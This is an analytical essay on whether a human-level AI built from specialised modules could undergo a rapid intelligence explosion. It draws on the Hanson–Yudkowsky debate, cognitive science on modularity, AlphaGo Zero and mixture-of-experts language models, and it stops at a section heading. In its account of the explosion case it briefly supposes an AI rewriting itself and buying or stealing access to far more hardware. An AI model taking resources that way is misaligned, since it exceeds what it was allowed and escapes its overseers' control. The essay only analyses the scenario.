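# Modular architecture of human-level AI and its implications for rapid self-improvement

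## The argument and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI systems, including themselves, at an increasing rate, and so far surpass human ability in a short time. People have disagreed since the 1960s about whether anything like this could happen. Part of the disagreement is about the internal structure of a human-level AI, meaning a system that can do nearly all the mental work people do, about as well as they do it. Such a system might be a single general learner that uses the same machinery for every task, or a collection of modules, parts that each do one kind of subtask and that an engineer can change largely without changing the rest. For example, one module might recognise objects while another plans routes.

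Running this AI on a thousand times as many computers might make it much cleverer if it is a general learner. If it is a collection of different parts, the gain might be small, because some parts may have no use for the extra computers and the others may need enormous amounts of computing for each small improvement. Sceptics of a sudden intelligence explosion rely on this possibility.

### Four premises

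Their argument runs as follows.

1. A human-level AI will consist of many specialised modules.
2. Some of these modules already run close to as efficiently as they can, while others approximate problems whose cost rises steeply with each gain.
3. So extra hardware adds little to the system's overall ability.
4. Rapid self-improvement by spreading onto available hardware needs large gains from that hardware.

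Conclusion: an intelligence explosion of this kind is unlikely.

This reconstruction draws on the economist Robin Hanson, the technology writer Ramez Naam, the philosopher David Thorstad and a forum essay, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*. The link between modularity and speed comes from the forum essay, which suggests that if intelligence is modular, nobody will ever reach a point where they can suddenly build something that keeps extending itself, and progress will come from painstaking work on one narrow system after another. The essay offers this as a possibility and gives little evidence for it.

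Naam calculates how self-improvement would slow if designing more intelligent minds became steeply harder. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the other side of the question, quotes the calculation at length. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can do twice the team's design work, but that is only enough to design a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. The AI's successor is therefore about 70% as intelligent as the AI. Naam's later version starts from a more favorable assumption, that an AI of intelligence 1 can build an AI of intelligence 2. If the square law holds from there, successive generations have intelligence 1, 2, 2.8 and 3.4, and the series levels off at 4. If difficulty grew only in proportion to intelligence, each generation would be twice as intelligent as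 the last.

Nobody has measured the exponent, and Naam picks the square for illustration. Naam also points out that the model leaves out new hardware. It shows that steep computing requirements could stall self-improvement on a fixed stock of computers, which is a weaker claim than premise 3.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Thorstad cites evidence about hardware itself from work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all of these, exponential growth in computing power came with only linear gains in performance. The summary adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, but computers have plainly not become 33 million times more intelligent.

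How damaging this is depends on how ability is measured. In chess, for example, every additional 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. *Complexity no Bar to AI* shows the same gap between measured ability and its effects by reconstructing the complexity argument in eight steps. Two of them rarely appear in short versions: that an agent which solves slightly larger problems earns only slightly greater rewards, and that slightly greater rewards have only small long-run consequences. Premise 3 needs similar assumptions if "overall ability" means what a system can bring about in the world.

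### Networks, search and steep costs

Premise 2 relies on some ideas from computer science. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large formulas made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. Training sets the weights. A program feeds the network many examples, measures the errors in its output, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the errors. The weights normally stay fixed when people later use the trained network, and the computation used at that stage is called inference compute.

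One run of an input through the network is a forward pass. The number of layers fixes the number of steps it takes, so a 50-layer network that labels photographs does 50 layers' worth of work on an easy photograph and on a hard one. A second computer lets the owner label twice as many photographs. It does nothing for the accuracy of any one label, because the pass ends where it always ended. Such a network is a natural candidate for the sort of module that has little to gain from more machines. (The owner could also spend the machines on training a bigger network, which is a different use of them and a slower one.)

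Other mental work looks more like search, which means generating many candidate answers, plans or proofs and comparing them to find a good one. For example, a delivery driver who wants the shortest round trip through a list of towns has 181,440 trips to compare if there are 10 towns, and about 61 quadrillion if there are 20. Extra computers always help with search because they can look at more candidates, but they may help very little.

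How small depends on how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, *n*. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps rises like a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and exponential if each unit added to *n* multiplies the number of steps by some constant, as with 2ⁿ. The table gives the number of steps in each case, and the time the exponential method would take on a machine that does a billion steps a second.

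| Size *n* | Polynomial cost, *n*² | Exponential cost, 2ⁿ | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 20 | 400 | about 1 million | a thousandth of a second |
| 40 | 1,600 | about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 80 | 6,400 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |

If both methods get a thousand times more hardware and the same amount of time, the polynomial method can handle problems about 32 times larger than before, while the exponential method goes from size 40 to size 50. For the exponential method, each doubling of the hardware adds one to the size, however much hardware there was to begin with, and this is what "cost rises steeply with each gain" means.

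The driver's problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no one knows a fast method that solves all cases. A commenter on *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* pointed out that an AI would face such problems while improving itself, for instance in laying out circuits and managing memory. But the commenter added that the computation may be manageable at the sizes that matter in practice, and that the cases that come up may be regular enough to be much easier than the worst ones. The commenter also noted that people and programs use heuristics, which are rules or learned judgements that often find a good answer without guaranteeing one. The table alone is therefore not enough to support premise 2, which also needs the claim that even approximate answers require steeply more computation as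 they get better.

### The case for an explosion

The opposing claim is older. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). Good reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough, a condition that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include when they quote the passage in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

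Good's passage doesn't mention spare computers, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom added to the argument in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He observed that because an AI is software, once the first one exists, another copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it on. He also thought it much harder to get from the technology of the time to human-level AI than to get from there to superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He thought the last stage might take days. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay published six years later, Bostrom (2009) described the process as a loop in which an easily modifiable AI makes a smarter version of itself, the smarter version does the same, and each cycle takes less time than the one before.

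*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tries to state the dispute in terms that both sides could accept. Its key quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much further improvement an AI gets from using its improvements to improve itself. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile led on average to *k* new ones. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. The Chicago pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the promptly released neutrons alone had produced a *k* of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of self-improvement likewise depends on both the size of the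 return and the delay before it can be reinvested.

In this scheme, the sceptics expect what Yudkowsky calls an intelligence "fizzle". If an amount of work *w* yields an improvement of only log(*w*), reinvestment soon stops mattering. A million units of work return about 14 (in natural logarithms), and adding those 14 to the original million raises the return by roughly one part in a million. At the other extreme, an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to far more hardware, and uses the gains at once, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Existing machines matter to the case for an explosion mainly because they shorten the delay. Later writers call a large enough stock of them a hardware overhang.

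Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence for high returns. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though one might expect it to if each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last. Yudkowsky says that this argument is heavily oversimplified and that nobody has a strong grasp of how hard it would be to improve a general AI by adding resources.

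One objection to the argument is that general intelligence does not exist. The AI researcher François Chollet based this objection on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answers that most of those problems belong to universes where the future has no describable relation to the past. In the actual world there is such a relation, and a learner can be general enough by exploiting it. This answer seems right, but it leaves open whether the best way to exploit the world's regularities is a single method or many specialized ones.

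The two sides come closest to disagreeing directly about an assumption in a forum post, *Why AI may not foom* ("foom" is slang for a sudden explosion). The post models the speed of self-improvement as the product of the hardware an AI has and the ease of finding further upgrades. Doubling the hardware then doubles the speed, provided that the AI can divide the search for upgrades perfectly among its machines. The post treats this assumption as a reasonable approximation, but anyone who holds premise 3 has to reject it for a system of unlike parts.

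Even if they are right to reject it, an AI could still improve through better software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* focuses on this route. Its analysis assumes only ordinary improvements in AI software that help produce further improvements, without sudden jumps. The four premises do not rule this out. To do so, a sceptic must add the premise that better software for many separate modules is also slow to find.

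### Capable, fast and local

Much of the writing on this subject conflates three claims that can be true or false independently, partly because of the word "singularity". Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, describes the singularity as a point in time where machine intelligence "starts to run away" and a new, more intelligent "species" begins to inhabit the earth. This description combines a claim about how capable machines become with a claim about how suddenly they do so.

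"Very capable" AI is far better than people at nearly all mental work, whenever it arrives. The modular argument is compatible with AI becoming this capable, since engineers could improve the parts one by one for decades. Hard problems don't prevent it either, because they are hard for human brains too. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that, to outdo humanity, machines would merely need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave people.

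Speed here refers to how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book on the subject, gives his categories: a slow transition takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The argument from modules bears most directly on fast transitions, which leave no time to build new hardware, so the AI must use what is already installed.

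In a local explosion, a single project leaves the rest of the world behind. Hanson mainly doubts this kind of explosion. His reason, set out in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), is that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Someone can share those doubts and still expect very rapid change. Yudkowsky tentatively attributes to Hanson a middle case between fizzle and explosion, in which no single AI matters much compared with the world economy, but the economy's doubling time falls to between a month and a year.

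Speed and locality may also depend on which feedback loop drives the explosion. Davidson (2025) expects an explosion in software alone to concentrate power in one company or country. An explosion that also involves chip design and manufacturing would spread power across many countries and industries. It might start more gradually but could still become very fast.

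## What a module is, and whether the human mind is made of them

The sceptics' first premise is that a human-level AI will consist of many specialised modules. Much of its support comes from the human brain, the only system known to have done human-level mental work. But people use the word "module" in at least four ways, and evidence for one kind may have no bearing on another.

### Four meanings of "module"

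The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word "module" its technical sense in psychology in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features he thought typical of a module. A module typically handles a narrow subject matter, runs automatically and fast, and gives simple outputs. It draws only on its own store of information, and its intermediate steps are not accessible to consciousness. It also occupies fixed circuits in the brain, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule.

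A system needs most of these features to some degree to count as a module, but the crucial one is informational encapsulation. An encapsulated system cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind when it processes its inputs. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. The lines still look unequal to a viewer who has measured them and knows they are equal, because the part of the visual system that judges their length cannot use what the viewer has just learned.

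Fodor thought that only perception, language and similar "input systems" were modular. He argued that the central systems that settle what a person believes cannot be encapsulated, because any fact may turn out to bear on any other. Botany might constrain astronomy if somebody could think of the connection. This is a difficulty for the sceptics' first premise, since scientific research is the sort of thinking that Fodor puts outside the modules. It fits their second premise better. An encapsulated system is fast and uses little computation partly because it draws on so little information, whereas reasoning has no such limit on the information it may need.

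Evolutionary psychologists hold that reasoning and decision-making are modular too, a view known as massive modularity. They define a module more loosely than Fodor does. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), define it by its functional specialisation: natural selection shaped it to do a particular job, and it processes only inputs in a suitable format, though it may have access to a great deal of the mind's information. A mechanism for noticing people who take a benefit without giving anything in return could draw on memories of who owes what to whom and still be a module by this definition, but not by Fodor's.

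In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon describes a more general concept, the "nearly decomposable" system, which applies to gases and companies as well as minds. The parts of such a system interact weakly, though not negligibly. Each part behaves almost independently of the others over short periods and depends on them only in an aggregate way over long periods.

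Simon's example is a perfectly insulated building. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room settles to nearly one temperature within hours, while the building as a whole takes days. During those days, one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperatures. Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of difference between them. The rate is large if the two share a partition, small if a room wall separates them, and zero if they do not touch. The building is nearly decomposable because every rate between rooms is below some small number ε.

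Programmers use "module" in another sense, to mean a component with fixed kinds of input and output, whose insides an engineer can replace without touching the other components. *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* (Thórisson, 2009) describes robots and conversation programs built this way, some from more than 80 components, including speech recognisers bought from other companies. Such components are often far from independent in Simon's sense, because one may need another's exact output at every moment. Konrad Hinsen writes in a blog post that Simon's architecture is uncommon in software.

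| Meaning of "module" | Test | Example that passes | A test the example fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor's input system | Does it work without information stored elsewhere in the mind? | The part of vision behind the Müller-Lyer illusion | Software component: no engineer can swap it for another |
| Evolved specialist | Did natural selection shape it for a particular job? | A detector of cheats that consults memory | Fodor's: it uses information from elsewhere |
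| Simon's subsystem | Is it nearly independent in the short run, and affected only by aggregates in the long run? | A room in the insulated building | Evolved specialist: it has no evolved job |
| Software component | Can an engineer replace its insides and leave the rest alone? | A robot's speech recogniser | Simon's: the program that answers needs each word at once |

The modules in the sceptics' argument are specialised, like those of the evolutionary psychologists, and replaceable, like those of the programmers. They need not be encapsulated or innate, so much of the dispute between Fodor and his critics doesn't matter here. Some psychologists think it is partly misplaced in psychology too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pietraszewski and Wertz argued in 2022 that defenders of massive modularity mean specialisation while opponents mean encapsulation, so the two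 sides are arguing about different things. Egeland replied that many people on both sides care mainly about whether each mechanism has a restricted subject matter, so their disagreement is real.

### Reasons to expect parts

Simon also argued that evolution should produce things with parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who are often interrupted and whose unfinished assemblies fall apart when they stop work. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly of 1,000 pieces. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten pieces and joins them together. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption as each piece is added, Tempus completes only 44 watches per million attempts, while Hora completes nine in ten of the small assemblies. Hora needs 111 of these for each watch, but Tempus still takes about 4,000 times as long to make one. *The Architecture of Complexity* argues that living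 things likewise evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms.

Peter Carruthers, the philosopher who has defended massive modularity at greatest length, similarly argues that evolution could not have improved a complex mind unless it could change the parts separately. But the parts of an organism often can't change separately. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mutation cannot easily change only the number of lungs, because that number depends on the same developmental machinery that makes the rest of the body symmetrical. A brain area also seems able to grow only so far unless others grow too.

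Separate parts would only partly help the sceptics' case, because they might also make a mind easier to upgrade. Another of Simon's examples is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who can only try whole combinations will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can work on one dial at a time and will need only about 500 attempts in total, on average. A mind made of separately adjustable parts might be improved one part at a time in the same way if there were an equivalent of the click, such as a reliable test of whether changing one part had improved the whole.

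Another argument for modules is that a mechanism that had to consider everything a person knows before each decision would never finish. Barrett and Kurzban point out that a specialised mechanism can have information about its problem built in, and so avoid considering most of the possibilities. This is a good reason for a mind to contain specialised knowledge, but a weaker reason for it to have separate modules. A general reasoner with good habits of looking things up could have access to everything the person knows and still be just as selective.

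### Evidence from the brain

Brain damage can remove one ability and leave most of the others intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists patients who can no longer recognise faces, see colour, perceive motion or use complex grammar, but are otherwise cognitively normal. Researchers have linked several of these abilities to particular areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. For example, they have linked motion perception to an area called MT and face recognition to the fusiform gyrus.

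These cases are strong evidence that the adult brain has separable parts. But nearly all of them concern perception and language, where even Fodor expected modules. Brain damage provides little evidence for separate modules in high-level reasoning. The areas are also less specialised than their names suggest. The fusiform "face area" also becomes active when people look at cars and birds, and Broca's area, which scientists once thought was dedicated to producing speech, also helps with recognising actions and imagining movements. Most sizeable regions of the cortex take part in several kinds of task. This is a problem for anyone who expects one area per job, but less of a problem for Carruthers, who allows modules to share parts.

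The case for a general learner starts with the cortex, whose circuits follow a similar layered pattern almost everywhere, whether an area processes sounds or plans. Areas can also take on different functions. In people blind from birth, parts of the cortex that normally process vision respond to sound and touch, including Braille. Kittens that grow up seeing only horizontal or only vertical stripes later have trouble seeing lines in the other direction. This suggests that an area's speciality depends heavily on the signals it receives during development.

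The uniformity has limits. Anatomists distinguish 52 areas in each half of the cortex by the arrangement of their cells, and specific genes affect how particular cortical structures develop. Brain structures beneath the cortex, such as the hippocampus, which is important for forming memories, have quite different circuits.

Still, the two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. One learning method could produce many specialised parts by working on different inputs, and damage to one part would then remove one ability, just as it would if evolution had designed that part in detail. The difference matters for how quickly an AI could improve. If engineers must design each part by hand, progress may be as painstaking as *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* supposes. But if one method builds all the parts, a better method might improve them together,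 even though the finished system looks modular.

### Reasoning about vowels and beer

The most famous evidence for modules in reasoning comes from a card puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other"? The answer is A and 7, since an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people get this wrong. They usually leave out the 7 and often add the 4, which cannot break the rule whatever is behind it.

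Now suppose that each card stands for a customer in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. The logic is the same as before, but most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

In 1989 Leda Cosmides proposed that people have an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats, which the second puzzle triggers and the first does not. Barrett and Kurzban call this proposal perhaps the "opening salvo" in the debate over massive modularity. The result counts against the idea that people reason with a single logical mechanism that works the same way whatever the problem is about. But a general learner would behave in the same way if it had more practice with permissions than with rules about vowels. Patients could help settle the matter if some lost only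 the ability to reason about social exchange. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, such deficits appear together with other social impairments.

### Why test scores rise together

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a "general factor", a single number for each person that accounts for much of the variation in the scores. The pattern might suggest that one general mechanism lies behind every test, and the psychologists Rabaglia, Marcus and Lane have used it as evidence against massive modularity.

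However, independent modules can produce the same pattern if each test uses many of them. Suppose a mind has four modules, A, B, C and D. In each person, a separate coin toss decides whether each module is good, worth 1 point, or poor, worth 0, so knowing that someone has a good A doesn't help you predict their B, C or D. Each of four tests uses three of the modules, and a person's score on a test is the sum of those three modules' points.

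| Test | Modules used | Average score of people with 3 on test 1 | Average score of people with 0 on test 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | A, B, D | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | A, C, D | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | B, C, D | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The average score on every test is 1.5, so people who excel at test 1 are well above average on all the others. Any two tests share two of their three modules, so their correlation is 2/3. A statistician looking for a general factor would find one that explains 75% of the variation, even though no module is used in all four tests. More generally, if there are *N* equally important modules and each test uses *k* of them at random, the average correlation between tests is about *k*/*N*. With 100 modules and 30 per test, that is 0.3.

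So the general factor is compatible with either a general mechanism or a large collection of modules, and it is hard to distinguish between them using test scores alone. Yudkowsky (2002) also points out in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* that test scores measure the differences between people, whereas someone who wants to build a mind needs to know about the machinery people have in common. If everyone had an equally good copy of some vital mechanism, it would not show up in the correlations.

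### Chemistry and the toolbox

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, raised a well-known objection to the modular picture in an online argument about whether the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero was evidence for a sudden intelligence explosion. Bensinger pointed out that humans did not evolve separate modules for theoretical physics, chemistry and computer science. Natural selection never favoured anyone for being good at these subjects, and the abilities came as by-products of others that it did favour. Bensinger therefore doubted that engineers would build an AI that matches people at chemistry long before one that matches them at mechanical engineering. Bensinger expected general reasoning to be complicated and need many insights, but thought that once it worked, these abilities would arrive more or less together.

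Defenders of modularity replied that people can do chemistry without a chemistry module. A toolbox is modular, but it contains a saw, a drill and a screwdriver rather than a separate tool for building each kind of furniture. Each tool does a narrow subtask, and most jobs need several of them. The toolbox is general because its tools together cover most of what a job might require. In the same way, a chemist might use modules for picturing shapes, remembering sequences, estimating quantities and following an argument. Barrett and Kurzban's account helps explain how old modules could do this new work. A module accepts any input in the right format, so it can process things it did not evolve to process.

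The reply refutes the claim that modules must match school subjects. It is much weaker against Bensinger's prediction that abilities will arrive together, and may even support it. Suppose an AI has good versions of B, C and D but lacks A. Of the four tests above, it can do only test 4. When engineers add A, it becomes able to do the other three all at once. If chemistry and engineering use mostly the same tools, a missing shared tool holds back both. Whether real abilities arrive this way depends on how much their tools overlap and on whether the last tools work well from the start. Hanson's view that thousands of modules have to improve suggests a more gradual process.

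Fodor objected to massive modularity on the grounds that something has to send each input to the right module, and a mechanism that can do this for every subject looks like a general one. Barrett answers by comparing modules to enzymes, which float among many chemicals and act only on those that fit them. Modules could likewise take whatever matched their format from a shared workspace, without a dispatcher. Combining their results is harder, since a plan may involve facts about tools, people and the weather. Carruthers suggests that language combines them. If that is right, or if the brain does have a general dispatcher, a few central parts contribute to almost everything, and improving one of them would help far more than improving an ordinary module.

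A participant in the same argument who leaned towards the modular view named two findings that would change their mind. One was a fairly confident scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, which neuroscientists have not reached. The other was a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex.

### Modules without slowness

Someone can believe that intelligence has specialised parts without expecting slow progress in AI, whatever the brain turns out to be like. The clearest example is Yudkowsky, whose 2002 paper describes intelligence as a "supersystem" of many interdependent subsystems. Each has an internal job, as the heart does. The heart supplies oxygen to the whole body rather than serving one task such as chasing prey, and a person dies without it. Yudkowsky blames many of AI's early failures on "physics envy", the search for one simple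 principle behind all intelligence.

In this picture, each subsystem contributes to many talents and each talent needs many subsystems, so the subsystems do not correspond to subjects or skills. Yudkowsky doubted that engineers could match people even in most single fields by building a specialised program for each. Thórisson also thinks of the mind as a large collection of unlike parts, and stresses how densely they are connected. He argues that attention and learning have to operate across the whole system, so engineers cannot get them by assembling components with fixed inputs and outputs. If he is right, the brain meets only half of the definition that the sceptics need, because it has specialised parts but changing one may mean changing many others.

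Yudkowsky nevertheless expected that an AI built from such parts could improve itself by reprogramming its own subsystems. Unlike a brain, it could also run on added hardware, perhaps hundreds of times what it started with if an early success brought in money. He cited an estimate that human ancestors' prefrontal capacity grew about sixfold relative to other primates over five million years. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years.

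In the paper, Yudkowsky accepts that self-improvement may at first have the steeply diminishing returns that sceptics emphasise. It may resemble a simple search in which exponentially more computing yields only linear gains, and human programmers will do most of the useful work. He thought a sufficiently intelligent system would get past this stage because each improvement would reveal further ones, and that it would then be a strange coincidence if progress stopped for long at exactly the human level. But he gives no rate, and writes that we have "no idea how fast progress will occur" once self-improvement no longer needs human help.

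## How modular today's AI systems are

An AI system can have parts because engineers designed it that way, because training produced specialists inside a single network, or because someone connected a finished network to other programs. The sceptics predict, as their first premise, many specialised parts that people can change one at a time. How well this prediction fits an existing system depends a good deal on where the system's parts came from.

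### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about what to conclude from a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built the original AlphaGo from several parts. A "policy network" proposed promising moves, and a "value network" estimated who was winning. A fast, crude player checked that estimate by playing the game out to the end, and a search program used all three to look ahead. The policy network first learned from human experts' moves. According to DeepMind (2017), the networks also received a few features of each position that engineers had designed by hand. In March 2016 a version of this program beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

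Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, has fewer parts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network that takes in only the stones on the board and outputs both the probability of each move and an estimate of the winner. AlphaGo Zero has no crude player and doesn't learn from human games. It starts with random moves and learns by playing against itself. In each position, the search usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone, and training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choice and the eventual winner. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips while the older version used 48.

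To measure how much the merger itself contributed, the team also trained four versions of the system on the same games, using either one network or two and either the old layer design or a newer one. The newer layers added over 600 points on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, and merging the two networks added about another 600. A 600-point advantage multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by about 30. The merged network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting winners. Silver and colleagues attribute part of the gain to saved computation, and more of it to having to use one internal description of the board for both predictions.

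In this case, merging two modules made the whole system stronger. The search remained a separate, human-written program, and without it the network was more than 2,000 points weaker.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's expectation that AI would depend on accumulated knowledge of each field and on special-purpose components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better, and one laboratory built it from a few general ideas. In two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without any self-improvement. Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that suits self-play.

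Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. Most useful software combines these tools in ways so complicated that managing the complexity is the main work. AlphaGo Zero added one more tool. A human-level AI would have to handle roughly the range of tasks in a whole economy, and Hanson saw no reason to think AlphaGo Zero's tool was the last it would need, or close to the last. He thought the best evidence on this question would be the complexity of broad, capable systems once they existed.

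The program's ratings support the part of Yudkowsky's reading about the new design better than the part about discarding human knowledge. DeepMind also built AlphaGo Master, which had the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but kept the human games and hand-made features. In DeepMind's tournament, the version that beat Lee rated 3,739, Master 4,858 and Zero 5,185. Most of the improvement came with the new design, and only the last 327 points came with discarding human knowledge.

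None of this addresses Hanson's point about breadth. Within two months DeepMind had applied almost the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but it trained a separate, specialized network for each game.

### What language models changed

The large language models that soon followed could do a broader range of tasks. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in 2020, was mostly one very large network built to a standard design called the transformer, and its architecture was arguably simpler than AlphaGo's. Yet it could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each.

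Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 had a simpler design and generalised more than even he had argued for, and that nothing like it should have existed if Hanson's view were right. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate written after the release of GPT-4, accepts that simple networks can do many unrelated things, but finds no clear prediction of this in what Yudkowsky wrote during the debate.

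On other points the review favours Hanson. Language models learn from a significant fraction of everything people have written, so they rely on human knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. They also need enormous amounts of computing power, whereas Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008. Nearly every laboratory now uses transformers, so an improvement one laboratory finds usually helps the others. Hanson had predicted this kind of sharing, which makes it harder for one project to get far ahead of everyone else.

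These points count against a sudden local explosion, but they don't support the idea of a separate component for each field. Hanson expected progress to take thousands of small insights, and so far it seems to have happened that way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways rather than a few big ones. But those improvements went into the data, training and design of a single network that every task uses.

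One participant in the 2017 argument wanted to see a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. The record since then is mixed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which describes an open model the Chinese company released in 2026, lists two types of attention layer (the part of a transformer that carries information between tokens), a separate encoder for images, and hundreds of "experts" in almost every layer. This design is more complex than GPT-3's. But apart from the image encoder, none of these parts, including the experts, has an assigned subject or skill.

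### How a mixture of experts works

In an ordinary transformer, each layer has a block of units that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller blocks instead, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

Suppose a layer has four experts, A, B, C and D, and its router uses two at a time. The router takes the list of numbers that represents the current token and computes a score for each expert, say 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. It picks A and C and rescales their scores to add up to 1, giving 0.6 and 0.4. The layer's output is then 0.6 times A's output plus 0.4 times C's, and B and D are not run. The next token may go to B and D, and the next layer has its own router and experts. Training adjusts the routers and experts together, so engineers don't decide what each expert is for.

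Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and 92 of them each contain 896 experts, from which the router picks 16 per token, plus two more experts that process every token. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, but uses only 104 billion of them (3.7%) on any one token. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the same two totals for the stronger version whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026.

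The layer sizes in *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a study of how to run the model efficiently, imply that one expert has about 33 million weights. The model's roughly 82,000 experts contain nearly all of its weights, and each token passes through about 1,500 experts. Before choosing experts, the router adds a correction to each one's score. In designs of this type, the correction keeps the router from sending every token to the same few experts.

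Designers use this arrangement because it lets a model store more without a proportional increase in the computation needed to run it. *Kimi K3* reports that scaling is about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for Kimi K2, the company's previous model, and attributes the gain to a sparser mixture of experts and to changes in how information flows along the text and through the layers. *MoRE* (2026) describes a trend towards larger numbers of smaller experts.

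| Model | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Total parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B (2024) | 8 | 2 | 141 billion | 28% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 384 | 8 | 1.04 trillion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 896 | 16 | 2.8 trillion | 3.7% |

There is little reason to expect these experts to match human faculties or school subjects. The router makes a separate choice for every token in every layer, so the numbers, commas and technical terms in a chemistry question go to different experts rather than to a single chemistry expert. Training rewards a division of labour only if it helps to predict the next token, and a specialist in punctuation may help with that as much as a specialist in chemistry. The pressure to spread the work evenly may also give an expert unrelated jobs.

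### What the experts specialise in

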